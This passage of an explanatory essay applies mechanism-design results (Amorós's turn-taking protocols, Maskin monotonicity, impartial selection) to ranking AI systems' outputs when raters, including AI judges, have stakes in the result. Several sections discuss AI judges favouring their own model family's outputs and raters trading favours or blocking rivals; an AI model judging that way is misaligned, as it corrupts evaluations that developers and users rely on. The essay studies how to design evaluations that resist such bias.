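No rules can meet all these requirements. A known friend removes the contradiction because it rules out some of the preferences the proof relies on.

A known enemy can do the same. Suppose rater 3 has C as an enemy and now speaks first, followed by raters 1 and 2. If all three name the same system, it wins. If only two agree, their choice wins unless the third rater is neutral between the two systems named, in which case the third rater's choice wins. If all three differ, C wins. When A is best, rater 3 can safely name it. Whatever rater 1 then says, rater 2 can elect only A or C, and elects A because it is neutral between them.

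### When raters have enemies

Minimal impartiality is not enough for the pass-or-name protocol to work. Amorós (2025) gives a counterexample with four systems, of which A is the best. The raters again speak in the order A's, B's, C's, D's. A's rater has D as an enemy, C's rater has A as an enemy, and D's rater has C as an enemy.

If the turn reached D's rater, it would name D. C's rater doesn't want A to win, so it may name B instead. B's rater therefore passes. A's rater then has no way to make A win, and if it prefers C to B, it names C, so A loses even though it is the best system.

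The 2025 paper changes the rules for raters with enemies. If such a rater names its own system, the turn still passes, and if it names its enemy, the enemy wins immediately. If it names any other system, a rater who is neutral between that system and the enemy chooses between them. Raters without enemies follow the old rules, and the last rater still chooses freely.

This stops a rater who is hostile to the best system from naming a third system just to block it, because the neutral rater will choose the best one. The hostile rater can still pass and hope that someone else will elect another system, so the order of the raters has to prevent that outcome.

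Take a panel in which A's rater has B as an enemy, B's has C, C's has A, and D's has none. The protocol works if the order is C's rater, D's, B's and then A's. Their options are as follows:

| Rater | Passes by naming | Elects at once | Lets a neutral rater choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| C's | C | A | If it names B, D's rater chooses A or B. If it names D, B's rater chooses A or D. |
| D's | D | A, B or C | |
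| B's | B | C | If it names A, D's rater chooses A or C. If it names D, A's rater chooses C or D. |
| A's | | Any system | |

Working backwards from A's rater, who would always name A, gives these winners:

| Best system | A's rater | B's rater | D's rater | C's rater (start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | A | A |
| B | A | A or D | B or D | B |
| C | A | A | C | C |
| D | A | D | D | D |

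When A is best, C's rater would like to stop A from winning but can't. If the rater names A, A wins directly. If the rater names B or D, a neutral rater chooses A. If the rater passes, A wins in a later turn.

When C is best, B's rater would pass to keep its enemy from winning, and A's rater would then elect A. But D's rater speaks before both of them and prefers C to A, so it names C, which means C's rater can safely pass.

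When B is best, B's rater can't get B elected and may try to elect D instead. D's rater would then pass, and D would win. C's rater prevents this by naming B at the start. D's rater then has to choose between A and B, and chooses B.

The same panel can elect the wrong system if A's and B's raters swap places, so that the raters for C, D, A and B speak in that order. Suppose A is best, D's rater prefers B to C, and C's rater prefers D to B. If the turn reached B's rater, it would name B. This is the worst result for A's rater, who can avoid it only by naming D, because C's rater would then choose D over B. D's rater foresees this and passes. C's rater could still get A elected by naming any system except C, but A is its enemy, so it passes too and D wins.

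To prevent this, Amorós requires the order to meet conditions on the last four raters:

- The system of the second-to-last rater must not be an enemy of either of the two raters who speak just before it.
- The system of the third-to-last rater must not be an enemy of the second-to-last.
- These two raters must not share an enemy.

Every minimally impartial panel has an order that meets the conditions. For the panel in this example, nine of the 24 possible orders meet them, and D's rater speaks second or third in all nine. In larger panels, the earlier raters can speak in any order.

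A designer may instead want to find the *worst* system, for example the one that gave the most harmful answer. Each rater then wants its own system not to be chosen. Amorós shows that two steps are enough if the panel is minimally impartial and A's rater has no enemy. First, A's rater names a system. If it names A, the designer accepts that. If it names another system, B, a rater who is neutral between A and B decides which of the two is worse. When A is worst, A's rater can't protect it by naming another system, because the neutral rater will choose A. When another system is worst, A's rater has no reason to protect that system.

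### From a winner to a full ranking

Full rankings need different rules. In the abstract of his 2023 paper on scholarship assignments, Amorós reports that some of the best-known turn-taking mechanisms used in practice are ineffective. He presents two that work, one for exactly three students and the other for four or more.

Under the assumptions of the scholarship model, the winner protocols can also be extended to produce a full ranking, though Amorós's own rules for rankings may differ. The raters first choose a winner, using the pass-or-name protocol if there are four or more labs and the protocol in which C's rater speaks first if there are three. The winner's rater then ranks all the other systems. Its own system already has first place, so the rater has no reason to misplace the others.

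Adding this second step doesn't change what the raters want in the first. Suppose the correct ranking is A, B, C, D. If C won instead of A, the final ranking would be C, A, B, D. B would fall from second to third, and D would stay last with the others in the wrong order, so the raters for B and D would both rather have A win. More generally, if another system wrongly wins, a rater's own system either drops a place or stays where it was while the others are misordered. Each rater therefore still wants its own system to win and, failing that, the best system.

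The extension fails if the winner's rater has an enemy among the systems, because the rater would put that system last. It could also fail if a rater has several friends, as an employee of a company that owns two of the labs might.

Adachi designed a turn-taking protocol for full rankings that allows raters to have several friends. Amorós describes a version that chooses a single winner. The panel considers the systems one at a time, and the raters who don't have that system as a friend vote in turn on whether it should win. A single yes elects it. If they all vote no, the panel moves to the next system. If only the last system remains, it wins without a vote.

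Suppose one rater works for a company that owns both A and B, while the other two work for the labs that make C and D. The panel votes on the systems in alphabetical order, and C is best. If the panel reaches C, the first rater will vote for it, because otherwise D will win. Knowing this, the other two raters reject A and B, since they both prefer C to either one. C therefore wins.

Enemies can also make this protocol choose the wrong output. In the earlier panel, A's rater has D as an enemy, C's rater has A, D's rater has C, and B's rater has none. If C is best, it would win if the panel reached it, but D's rater prevents that by voting for B, which needs only one yes vote to win. If D's rater also prefers B to A, nobody votes for A in the first round, and B wins.

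### How far ahead people think

Backward induction assumes that people can follow a chain of reasoning to its end. *Implementation by iterative dominance and backward induction* (Katok, Sefton and Yavas, 2002) compared simultaneous and sequential versions of the Abreu-Matsushima mechanism, a general scheme for getting people to report honestly. Finding the intended answer in the simultaneous version requires *iterated dominance*. A player rules out any strategy that is worse than some other strategy no matter what the other players do, assumes that the other players have done the same, and repeats the process with the strategies that remain. Participants usually avoided the strategies ruled out in the first step but took only a limited number of further steps.

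Sefton and Yavaş reached a similar conclusion in an earlier experiment. They note that their experiment was a very special test, because the designer was trying to produce an outcome that was worse for the participants than another available one. Raters on a scholarship or lab panel may find it easier to cooperate with the designer, since most of them want the best system to win when their own can't.

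*Dominance-Solvable Games* (Wang, 2025), a set of lecture slides, summarises the experimental evidence since 1995 on how many steps of iterated dominance people take. Nearly everyone takes at least one, and the median is two. At least 10% of people take two steps, and the same is true of three and four steps. Wang notes that the median may be an oversimplification.

By that standard, solving the pass-or-name game completely is demanding, because A's rater has to work out what D's rater would do, then C's, then B's, before choosing. But it can choose well without doing all this. If another system is best, A's rater can guarantee its second-favourite result by naming that system, while passing can get A elected only if a later rater makes a mistake. If A is best, A's rater only has to trust that the next rater will name it.

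The 2025 protocol has a similar safe answer when the best system is neither the first rater's own nor its enemy. For instance, when B is best, C's rater can name B and leave D's rater to choose between A and B. C's rater doesn't have to foresee that passing might let D win. The designer could explain these safe answers to raters in advance instead of expecting them to solve the game.

Explanation may not be enough, though, because some participants in the turn-taking experiment by Aghion and colleagues still reported dishonestly. That experiment used a different mechanism from those described here, so its failure rate doesn't directly apply to them.

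### How far ahead language models think

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) measures how many steps of strategic reasoning language models can follow, using games in which each depth of reasoning leads to a different move. In one game, two players each request an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it, plus a bonus of 24 if they ask for exactly 2 less than the opponent. A player who ignores the opponent asks for 70. A player who expects the opponent to ask for 70 asks for 68, one who expects 68 asks for 66, and so on.

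Zhang and Sarkar tested four models on four such games, with up to ten steps of reasoning. When told how deeply the opponent reasoned, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro chose exactly the right move in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41% to 54%, but it was within one step at least 91% of the time. It usually calculated each best response correctly and then stopped a step too early.

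The models did much worse in some games when they had to infer the opponent's depth from 30 past moves. Even when those moves contained little noise, accuracy was 10% to 18% in an auction game and at most 2.5% in a game about dividing a sum, but it stayed above 80% in the request game.

| Model | Request game, depth described | Request game, depth inferred | Auction, depth described | Auction, depth inferred |
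|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0% | 81.0% | 54.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0% | 90.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5% | 80.5% | 91.0% | 18.0% |

A four-lab protocol needs far fewer than ten steps, so these models can probably do the calculation if the designer tells them each judge's preferences. They may have more trouble if they must learn from experience how the other judges behave. A judge that stops reasoning even one step early can change the result. Suppose C is best, but C's judge would choose B if its turn came. A's judge might assume that B's judge will honestly name C, and so conclude that passing does no harm. B's judge, expecting C's judge to choose B, would also pass, and B would win.

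Zhang and Sarkar gave the models explicit payoffs, whereas an AI judge that overrates its own family may not be pursuing a payoff. If every judge sincerely believes its own family's system is best, every judge passes in the pass-or-name protocol, and the last judge's family wins whatever the quality of its output. The three-rater scholarship rule avoids this problem, as shown earlier. Forbidding judges to name their own family's system would not fix the pass-or-name protocol, because the first judge would then decide every contest alone and its own family could never win.

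### Thousands of prompts

Even in an evaluation with thousands of prompts, the delay from taking turns depends more on the number of raters than on the number of prompts. The first rater can answer for the whole batch, the second can then answer only the prompts on which the first passed, and so on. With four labs, no prompt needs more than four answers, even under the 2025 protocol, because a neutral rater's choice always ends the game.

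Most prompts need fewer answers. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts and each of the four systems is best on a quarter of them. If A's rater names the best system whenever it isn't A, that rater passes on 250 prompts, and B's rater then names A on those. The panel gives 1,250 answers, counting passes, whereas having all four raters report on every prompt would take 4,000. A's rater gives 1,000 of the 1,250, but if no rater has an enemy, the designer can rotate the order so that each gives about 313.

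A single rater's word often settles a prompt, so if that rater is mistaken, nobody corrects the error. The other raters also have to be available and able to judge the outputs, or the first rater may try passing. For expert work like GDPval's, where one comparison takes more than an hour, keeping qualified raters on call could be expensive.

A more serious problem is that labs usually care about their overall place, while the theorems treat each contest separately. Suppose the designer ranks systems by the number of prompts they win, and A and B are nearly tied for first. B is then in effect an enemy of A's rater, who would rather see C win a prompt where B is best, because a win for C doesn't threaten A's lead. Under the pass-or-name protocol, A's rater can name C, and the game ends with the wrong winner.

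If the designer knows that A and B are close rivals, it can treat them as enemies and use the 2025 protocol. With four labs and no other enemies, the panel is still minimally impartial, since C's and D's raters can cover every pair that A's and B's can't. But C's and D's raters may also have rivals they want to hold back, and the designer may not know which ones. Hiding the running totals would help only a little, because the labs can often guess their closest competitors from public leaderboards.

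Repeated contests also let raters trade favours. A's rater could name B on one prompt and expect B's rater to return the favour on another. Such deals would be harder to enforce if each rater's answers for the whole batch were collected before the next rater saw any of them, but raters could still agree to trade beforehand.

The designer could avoid these problems by running the protocol only once, after the raters have examined a large sample of outputs, and asking which system is best overall. That question would match what the labs care about. But every rater would need to know the overall order, which is harder than recognising the better answer to one prompt.

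Nobody appears to have published a trial of any of these turn-taking protocols on AI outputs. A first trial would be fairly cheap with AI judges. An evaluator could use maths or programming tasks with known answers, explicitly reward each judge when a system from its own model family wins, and count how often the protocol selects the best system. A second run without the reward would show whether the judges' ordinary self-preference is enough to make the protocol select the wrong one.

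## When raters do not all know the correct ranking

The protocols described so far assume that all raters know the correct ranking and know that the others know it too. This assumption is doubtful for AI outputs. GDPval's experts, for example, agreed with each other on only 71% of comparisons. If every disagreement was an honest mistake and all the experts were equally reliable, each picked the better output about 82% of the time. Four such experts would all agree on only 46% of comparisons. Raters of a long report may also notice different errors, and one who has found the decisive error can't tell whether the others have.

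When raters do not all know the correct ranking, what a designer can achieve depends on what they do know. Suppose they have all seen the same imperfect evidence, such as the results of a flawed benchmark, and nothing else. They then agree on which system is probably best, and each knows that the others agree. If neutral raters want that system to win, the earlier protocols can still work, but they produce the ranking that the evidence supports, including any mistakes. No protocol could do better, because the raters have no other information. AI judges trained on similar data may be close to this case if they tend to make the same mistakes.

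Accurate rankings are harder to elicit when each rater has noticed something different. Together the raters know more than any one of them, and the designer wants to learn everything they know. In other cases, the raters agree on the facts but value different qualities, so there may be no correct ranking to find. Economists have studied both problems in juries, committees and trade, and applying their results to AI outputs again extends them beyond the settings they studied.

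### Four labs with uncertain raters

In the pass-or-name protocol, each rater either elects another lab's system or passes by naming their own lab's. An invented example shows how private evidence affects this protocol. The raters of labs A, B, C and D speak in that order, and D's rater can elect any system.

This time, no rater knows for certain which system is best. Each of the four systems is equally likely to be the best, and each rater has a private signal that points to one of them. The signal points to the best system with probability 0.85 and to each of the other three with probability 0.05, and the raters' errors are independent. A rater values a win for its own lab at 1, a win for another lab at 0.5 if that lab's system is the best, and any other result at 0.

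Backward induction starts with D's rater, who elects D. C's rater can't get C elected, so they elect whichever of A, B and D their signal points to. If the signal points to C, the other three are equally likely to be best, and we can assume the rater picks one at random.

Suppose B's rater gets a signal that points to A and must choose between naming A and passing. Naming A is worth 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425. If it passes, C's rater elects B 12% of the time and correctly elects A or D as the best system 78% of the time. Passing is worth 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.51, so B's rater passes. It names another system only when its signal points to C, because C can't win once the turn reaches C's rater.

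A's rater can expect all this, and so it always passes:

| Rater | Signal points to | Value of naming that system | Value of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's | B, C or D | 0.425 | 0.492 |
| B's | A or D | 0.425 | 0.510 |
| B's | C | 0.425 | 0.377 |

If C is the best system, it wins only when the signal of B's rater points to it, which happens 85% of the time. If A, B or D is the best, it wins only when the signal of B's rater does not point to C (probability 0.95) and C's rater chooses the best system, either because that rater's signal points to it or by a lucky guess (0.85 + 0.05/3 = 0.867). The probability of both is 0.95 × 0.867 = 0.823. Averaging over the four cases gives (3 × 0.823 + 0.85)/4, so the best system wins 83% of the time.

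If all four raters honestly reported their signals and the designer elected the system with the most votes, breaking ties at random, the best system would win far more often:

| Correct signals | Probability | Chance that the best system wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.522 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.368 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.098 | 5/6 |
| 1 | 0.011 | 1/18 |

The total is 97.2%. The designer can't simply ask for honest votes, but the comparison shows how much information the protocol wastes. The protocol does slightly worse than a single neutral outsider with one such signal, who would be right 85% of the time. C's rater decides three quarters of the contests, and the signals of A's and D's raters never affect the result.

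The problem starts with A's rater, who now has a reason to pass. When everyone knows which system is best, a later rater will elect it anyway, so A's rater gains nothing by passing unless A is best. But when later raters can make mistakes, they will sometimes elect A wrongly. By naming B, A's rater would give up that chance and also risk being wrong about B.

These results don't depend much on the details. The raters behave the same way if they value another lab's deserved win at anything from 0.44 to 1. If C's rater always chose B when its signal pointed to C, A's rater would be the one to name C, and B's rater would always pass. The best system would still win 83% of the time.

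More accurate signals don't change the raters' behaviour either. When signals are right 97% of the time, A's rater still always passes. The best system wins 96.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% under plurality voting with honest raters. The protocol becomes more reliable as the raters' signals improve, but it never gives the designer much more evidence than a single rater would.

### When there is no correct order

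Suppose instead that the raters disagree only as a matter of taste, so no further evidence will settle which system is best. The designer must then decide what counts as the right result. A natural standard is that a system should win if most raters honestly think it is the best. Amorós calls such a standard *majoritarian*. His example is the choice of an Olympic host city, where committee members disagree about the bids and may also have political or corrupt reasons to ignore their own opinions.

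In 2018 he proved that, with an odd number of raters, no mechanism can implement a majoritarian standard unless every rater is neutral for every pair of systems. Here a rater is neutral for two systems if, whenever it thinks one of them is the best of all, it prefers that one to the other. The three-lab panel shows why a single stake is enough to break the mechanism:

1. Suppose A's rater thinks A is the best system and C's rater thinks B is. The opinion of B's rater decides which system has a majority.
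2. If B's rater privately thinks A is the best, A should win. If it thinks B is the best, B should win.
3. B's rater wants B to win in both cases, and may prefer A to C in both. The other two raters' opinions haven't changed, so their wishes haven't either.
4. All three raters want the same things in both cases, so any rules have the same equilibria in both, and the result is wrong in at least one of them.

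When every rater knew the correct ranking, one neutral rater for each pair was enough. If the correct order of A and B had been different, every neutral rater would have known it and wanted a different outcome. Here, a change in one rater's opinion can reverse the correct order, and the mechanism can respond only if what that rater wants changes too. In a panel with an odd number of raters, any rater might hold the deciding opinion on any pair.

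An even number of raters allows slightly more conflicts of interest, because one rater's change of mind can turn a majority into a tie but can't reverse it. Amorós shows that each pair of systems can then have at most one rater who isn't neutral between them. A panel with one rater from each of four labs exceeds this limit, since the raters from labs A and B both have a stake in how their labs' systems rank against each other.

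To see the contradiction, suppose that two of the four raters, including A's, think A is the best, while the other two, including B's, think B is. If A's rater came to think B was the best, B would have three supporters out of four and would have to win. But A's rater may want the same things before and after this change of mind, so B must also win the tie. The same reasoning about B's rater shows that A must win the tie.

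Giving up majority rule doesn't help if the designer still treats all raters alike and elects only systems that at least one rater thinks are best. If everyone on a panel thinks A is best, and the raters change their minds one at a time until everyone thinks B is best, the winner must change from A to B at some point. The rater whose change of mind changes the winner must be neutral for the pair. Since the standard treats raters alike, that rater could be anyone on the panel.

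The theorem depends on assumptions that a designer could try to change. It assumes that raters care only about who wins, so it might not apply if the designer pays them or if they have the mild preference for honesty that Yadav studied. The standard also gives every rater's opinion equal weight. The designer could instead let a rater's opinion be decisive only for pairs in which the rater has no stake, which is close to what impartial mechanisms do.

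Finally, each rater's wishes depend only on its own opinion. That makes sense for differences of taste, but not for raters with private evidence about a shared fact, as in the four-lab example. If A's rater learned that the other three signals all pointed to B, it would probably change its mind about which rival deserved to win.

Neutral raters alone don't guarantee success either. *The problem of aggregating experts' opinions to select the winner* (Amorós, 2017) shows that, under Nash equilibrium, a neutral panel with an odd number of raters, at least three, is enough if the raters never hold more than two different opinions about which system is best, but that no majoritarian standard can be implemented if three or more opinions are possible, even with a completely neutral panel.

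Suppose that three neutral outsiders disagree about which system is best. The first thinks it is A, the second B and the third C. No system has a majority, so the standard has to select one, say A. Suppose also that the third outsider prefers C to B and B to A. In the equilibrium that elects A, this outsider must be unable to get B or C elected, since they would prefer either one to A.

Now suppose the third outsider decides that B is best, while still ranking A last. Two of the three think B is best, so B should win. But the reports that led to A winning are still an equilibrium, because the third outsider can't change the outcome by reporting differently and nothing has changed for the other two.

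In *Legitimacy of collective decisions*, Kirneva and Nuñez (2023) give a more encouraging result for a choice between two options. Their protocol begins with an ordinary majority vote. In a panel of five, the designer then draws three voters at random and asks them in turn whether they approve of the winner. As soon as one approves, the winner is confirmed. If all three disapprove, a lottery decides, with each option's chance proportional to its votes.

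According to Kirneva and Nuñez, this method elects the option that most voters prefer, even if the voters don't know one another's preferences. It doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because it follows what the voters want instead of what they think is best. A lab could use it when most of the panel has no stake in the result, but three employees of the same lab on a panel of five would elect their employer's system.

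### Small doubts and Maskin monotonicity

A signal that is wrong 15% of the time is a large departure from common knowledge. Economists have also studied tiny departures, and their answer about what happens depends on a property called *Maskin monotonicity*. Suppose X is the right result in one situation. The situation then changes, but any result a rater now prefers to X is one that rater already preferred to X. A rule for choosing results is Maskin monotonic if X is still the right result after every such change.

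Maskin proved that any rule that can be implemented in Nash equilibrium has this property. If X was an equilibrium result before the change, no rater could gain by deviating, and the change gives no rater a new reason to deviate. The example with the three outsiders showed that the majority standard lacks this property.

Other types of equilibrium can implement rules that aren't monotonic, but only by ruling out some Nash equilibria. *Implementation with Near-Complete Information* (Chung and Ely, 2002) uses a small example to show why this approach is fragile. Two raters choose among results X, Y and Z. The first always likes Z most, then X, then Y. The second always likes X most, but prefers Y to Z in one situation and Z to Y in the other. The designer wants X in the first situation and Z in the second.

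The rules let the first rater accept or reject X. If it rejects X, the second rater's report decides between Y and Z. In the second situation, the second rater can never gain by reporting Y, so the first rater can expect a report of Z. The first rater therefore rejects X and gets Z, as the designer intended.

In another Nash equilibrium, the first rater accepts X because it expects the second to report Y. Economists usually dismiss this equilibrium because reporting Y is never better for the second rater than the alternative and is sometimes worse. But if the second rater is even slightly unsure which situation it is in, reporting Y might be the better choice, in which case this argument no longer rules out the wrong equilibrium.

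Chung and Ely prove that this problem extends beyond one mechanism. If raters have strict preferences and the designer relies on them never to use such inferior reports, only monotonic rules can still work when raters have arbitrarily small doubts about the correct ranking.

Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, reach a similar conclusion about mechanisms in which people move in turn. Their main example involves a buyer and a seller who both know whether a good is worth 14 or 10 to the buyer, while a court can't check. The buyer should pay what the good is worth. The mechanism works as follows:

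- If the buyer says that the value is high, the buyer pays 14.
- If the buyer says that it is low and the seller doesn't object, the buyer pays 10.
- If the seller objects, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and may then buy the good for 6. A buyer who accepts pays the 6 to the seller, who also receives the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller has to pay a fine of 9 too, and each side gets the good with probability one half.

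After an objection, a buyer who knows the good is worth 14 accepts the offer, because 14 − 6 = 8 is more than half of 14. A buyer who knows it is worth 10 refuses, because 10 − 6 = 4 is less than half of 10. The seller therefore gains by objecting to a lie and loses by objecting to the truth, so the buyer tells the truth.

Now suppose that each side has a very accurate but imperfect signal of the value, and that the buyer's is much more accurate than the seller's. If buyers are honest, a seller who has a high signal but hears "low" will conclude that its signal was wrong, and won't object. A buyer with a high signal can then say "low" and save 4. Honesty is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues show that the players can't get close to it by randomising either. With a slightly different pattern of errors, the buyer always saying "low" and the seller never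 objecting is even an equilibrium.

They also prove a general theorem for mechanisms with finitely many possible reports. If such a mechanism implements a rule that isn't Maskin monotonic, arbitrarily small doubts can give it a bad equilibrium whose result doesn't approach the right one as the doubts disappear.

Small doubts also seem to matter in practice. In the experiment by Aghion, Fehr and colleagues mentioned earlier, which used this mechanism, participants lied more often and more persistently when the value was slightly uncertain.

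### Whether the correct ranking survives small doubts

Neither theorem rules out protocols for finding the correct ranking. Amorós and colleagues note that, under the assumptions of their scholarship model, the rule "publish the correct ranking" is Maskin monotonic. With three labs, if the correct ranking changes from ABC to BAC, C's rater no longer prefers ABC to BAC, so monotonicity doesn't require the designer to keep publishing ABC. Any other change also reverses at least one pair of neighbours in ABC, and the rater who is neutral for that pair then prefers a different ranking to ABC.

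The rule is also monotonic for every panel that Amorós's Nash theorem covers, including panels whose raters have several friends and enemies, because only monotonic rules can be implemented in Nash equilibrium.

Chung and Ely also prove that, with at least three people, slightly stronger versions of Maskin's conditions guarantee that some mechanism works and keeps working when doubts are small enough. The scholarship panel appears to meet these conditions, because no two of its raters share a favourite ranking and, for each rater, some ranking is worse than the correct one. Panels with enemies can violate one of the conditions, so the result doesn't cover every such panel.

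Unfortunately, Chung and Ely's mechanism relies on the same kind of contest over numbers as Maskin's. Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues offer another mechanism, which they describe as robust to small doubts. Its payments can be as small as the designer likes and never occur in equilibrium, but the designer must be able to threaten raters with them.

Monotonicity doesn't guarantee that a *particular* protocol is robust. The noisy four-lab example is mildly reassuring about the pass-or-name protocol, since the protocol's error rate falls towards zero as the signals improve. But that example assumes that the signals are equally accurate and their errors are independent. The problem in the buyer and seller example arose because one side's signal was much more accurate than the other's. A similar gap is likely on a panel where some raters know the systems better than others.

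One defence of turn-taking mechanisms is that people usually know their own preferences better than others do. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, makes this argument in response to the theorem about turn-taking, and considers only doubts consistent with it. Chung and Ely likewise find that small doubts matter much less when people are sure of their own preferences, because a report that was inferior without the doubts remains inferior with them.

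This defence doesn't suit a panel of labs very well. C's rater knows it wants C to win, but its preference between A and B depends on which is better. The staff of A and B may know more about that than C's rater does.

### Committees with a known bias

A designer can assume from the start that raters have private evidence and look for the best rules available, rather than ask whether a protocol for well-informed raters still works when raters have some doubt. These rules may do worse than an honest vote, but they can still do better than ignoring the raters.

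*Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (Kattwinkel and Winter, 2026) solves this problem for a choice between two options. Each committee member has a private signal, and all members share the same known bias. They care about the truth but need less evidence than the designer does to prefer option A.

Their example has nine raters, each with a signal that is right two thirds of the time. The designer wants A if at least five signals favour it, while the raters want A if at least three do. To quantify the results, suppose that A and B are equally likely beforehand to be better, that the designer wants the better one, and that the raters want A unless the odds against it are worse than 16 to 1.

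Suppose A wins if it gets at least five of the nine votes. A rater whose signal favours B affects the result only if exactly four of the others vote for A. If the others are honest, four of the nine signals then favour A, which is enough for the rater to want A to win, so the rater lies and votes for A. If all nine raters reason like this, they all vote for A, and the designer learns nothing from the votes.

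The designer could adopt the rule the raters want, which lets A win with three votes. The raters would then vote honestly, but the better option would win only 68% of the time, compared with 86% under an honest majority vote.

Kattwinkel and Winter show that the designer can do better with a rule under which A wins if it gets neither too few nor too many votes. With the numbers above, A could win with four to eight votes and lose with nine. A rater whose signal favours B now affects the result in two cases. If exactly three others vote for A, lying gets A elected, which the rater would like. If all eight others vote for A, lying gets A rejected even though the evidence for A is overwhelming. The second case outweighs the first by about 14%, so the rater votes honestly.

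Under this rule the better option wins 79% of the time. Drawing lots when A gets exactly four votes would improve the result very slightly. Kattwinkel and Winter point out that ancient Jewish courts had a similar rule, under which a defendant went free if the judges unanimously found them guilty of a capital crime.

An AI lab would have trouble defending such a rule, since a system could lose because everyone voted for it. The designer also needs to know the strength of the bias and the accuracy of the signals, and has to stop the raters from sharing information before they vote. More importantly, the method works only if enough evidence would persuade every rater to want B, so it fails when a rater wants its employer's system to win no matter how bad that system is.

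*Assignment mechanisms with public preferences and independent types* (Silva, 2021) considers raters with this stronger kind of bias. The designer knows what the raters want, and the evidence doesn't change their preferences. If there are only two options and every rater has a favourite, Silva proves that the designer gains nothing by consulting the raters. With three or more options, a rater can still help choose among the ones it doesn't care about.

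Silva illustrates this with a costume contest among colleagues. Each of the three contestants wants to win, doesn't mind who wins otherwise, and has an honest view about whose costume is best. The organiser could pick one contestant at random to choose the winner from the other two, and that contestant would have no reason to lie. But suppose the second and third contestants think the first has the best costume, while the first prefers the second's. The first contestant then wins only two thirds of the time, despite having the most support.

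There are six equally likely combinations of opinions like this one. Silva changes the rules so that the most popular costume always wins in these six cases. For any opinion a contestant might report, the extra chance of winning in some cases exactly offsets the lost chance in others, so the change gives nobody a new reason to lie. The most popular costume also wins more often.

In the best mechanism for larger contests, each contestant gives points to the others. A contestant's score is the points they receive plus a bonus that grows with the points they give. Giving points to a rival makes that rival more likely to win, but the bonus offsets this, so the giver's own chance stays the same. If the contestants are alike beforehand and the organiser asks only for rankings, each contestant ranks everyone, including themselves, and loses points for ranking themselves high.

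Silva's mechanism requires each rater's private evidence to be independent of the others', apart from what everyone can see. The raters' private evidence in the four-lab example isn't independent, because it all depends on which system is best. A designer could use that connection by checking the reports against one another, as peer prediction does with payments.

A second weakness is that Silva's contestants are exactly indifferent between honest and dishonest reports. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, but other patterns of reporting that elect the wrong system may be equilibria too. If A's rater wanted to keep even one rival from winning, it could give that rival no points and the others more, without lowering A's chances.

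## Designs in which no rater can affect its own system's place

Silva's best rules leave each rater's own chance of winning unchanged only on average. Under an *impartial mechanism*, a rater cannot change its own system's place, whatever the other raters report. If the rules involve a lottery, it cannot change the chance of each place. A rater that cares only about its own system's place therefore has no reason to lie, even when raters make honest mistakes. It doesn't need to know the correct ranking, guess what the others know or work out an equilibrium.

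Impartial rules sacrifice some accuracy, so the best system will sometimes lose. With three labs, no rules can both give every rater a dominant strategy and always publish the correct ranking. Economists and computer scientists developed impartial rules for prizes, research grants and conference papers. The studies below did not test them on AI outputs, so the examples with labs again extend the results to a new setting.

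### Why ignoring a rater's own score is not enough

Suppose the raters of six labs score every system from 0 to 10, and the designer discards each rater's score for its own system. System B averages 8.0 over its five remaining scores, and System A averages 7.8. A's rater gave B an honest 8. If it gives B a 6 instead, B's average drops to 7.6 and A takes first place.

People do this when they get the chance. Olckers and Walsh describe a laboratory experiment in which participants prepared letters for posting, then counted and rated one another's work. When those reports decided who got a bonus, participants undercounted their peers' letters and marked down the quality. They cheated more in the quality ratings, where it is less obvious. The employees mentioned earlier, who marked down their rivals for a promotion, tended to inflate their grades for coworkers who weren't eligible for it.

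Discarding raters' scores for their own systems can reverse the order even when everyone is honest. Suppose A's rater is generous and gives A a 9 and B an 8, while B's rater is strict and gives A a 6 and B a 5. Both think A is better, but after the discard A has a 6 and B has an 8, so B ranks first.

### Splitting the labs into voters and candidates

A simple impartial rule separates the labs that vote from the labs that can win. Fischer and Klimm (2013), in *Optimal Impartial Selection*, analyse a version in which each rater nominates one or more rival systems:

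1. Toss a coin for each lab to make it a voter or a candidate.
2. Count only the nominations that voters give to candidates.
3. Choose the candidate with the most nominations, breaking ties by lot.

A voter can't win and a candidate's own nominations don't count, so no rater can help its own system. (If every lab turns out to be a voter, the designer picks one at random.)

Suppose there are six labs, A to F, and the raters of B, C, D and F nominate A, while those of A and E nominate B. A ought to win, with four nominations to B's two, but under this rule it wins only 45% of the time. Half the time, the coin makes A a voter, so it is ineligible to win.

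### Drawing the labs one at a time

Fischer and Klimm's *permutation mechanism* wastes fewer nominations. The designer draws the labs in random order, and the first becomes the leader with a count of zero. Each newcomer then challenges the leader:

1. Count the newcomer's nominations from labs already drawn, leaving out the leader's.
2. If that number is at least the leader's recorded count, the newcomer takes the lead.
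3. Record the new leader's count, now including the old leader's nomination.

The lab leading at the end wins, and a lab's nominations count only once it can no longer win. Otherwise, the leading lab's rater could keep it in the lead by not nominating a strong newcomer.

With the same nominations as before, suppose the order is D, B, F, A, E, C:

| Lab drawn | Newcomer's nominations against leader's count | Leader afterwards | Recorded count |
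|---|---|---|---|
| D | | D | 0 |
| B | 0 against 0 | B | 0 |
| F | 0 against 0 | F | 0 |
| A | 2 against 0 | A | 3 |
| E | 0 against 3 | A | 3 |
| C | 0 against 3 | A | 3 |

When A arrives, the designer counts the nominations from D and B. Once A has taken the lead from F, the designer also counts F's nomination, and A wins.

If the designer had drawn A first, B would have won. None of A's supporters would have come before it, so A would have started with no nominations and soon lost the lead. Over all 720 possible orders, A wins 69% of the time. That is much better than 45%, but drawing a single rater by lot and accepting its nomination is also impartial and would elect A 67% of the time.

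### What impartiality costs

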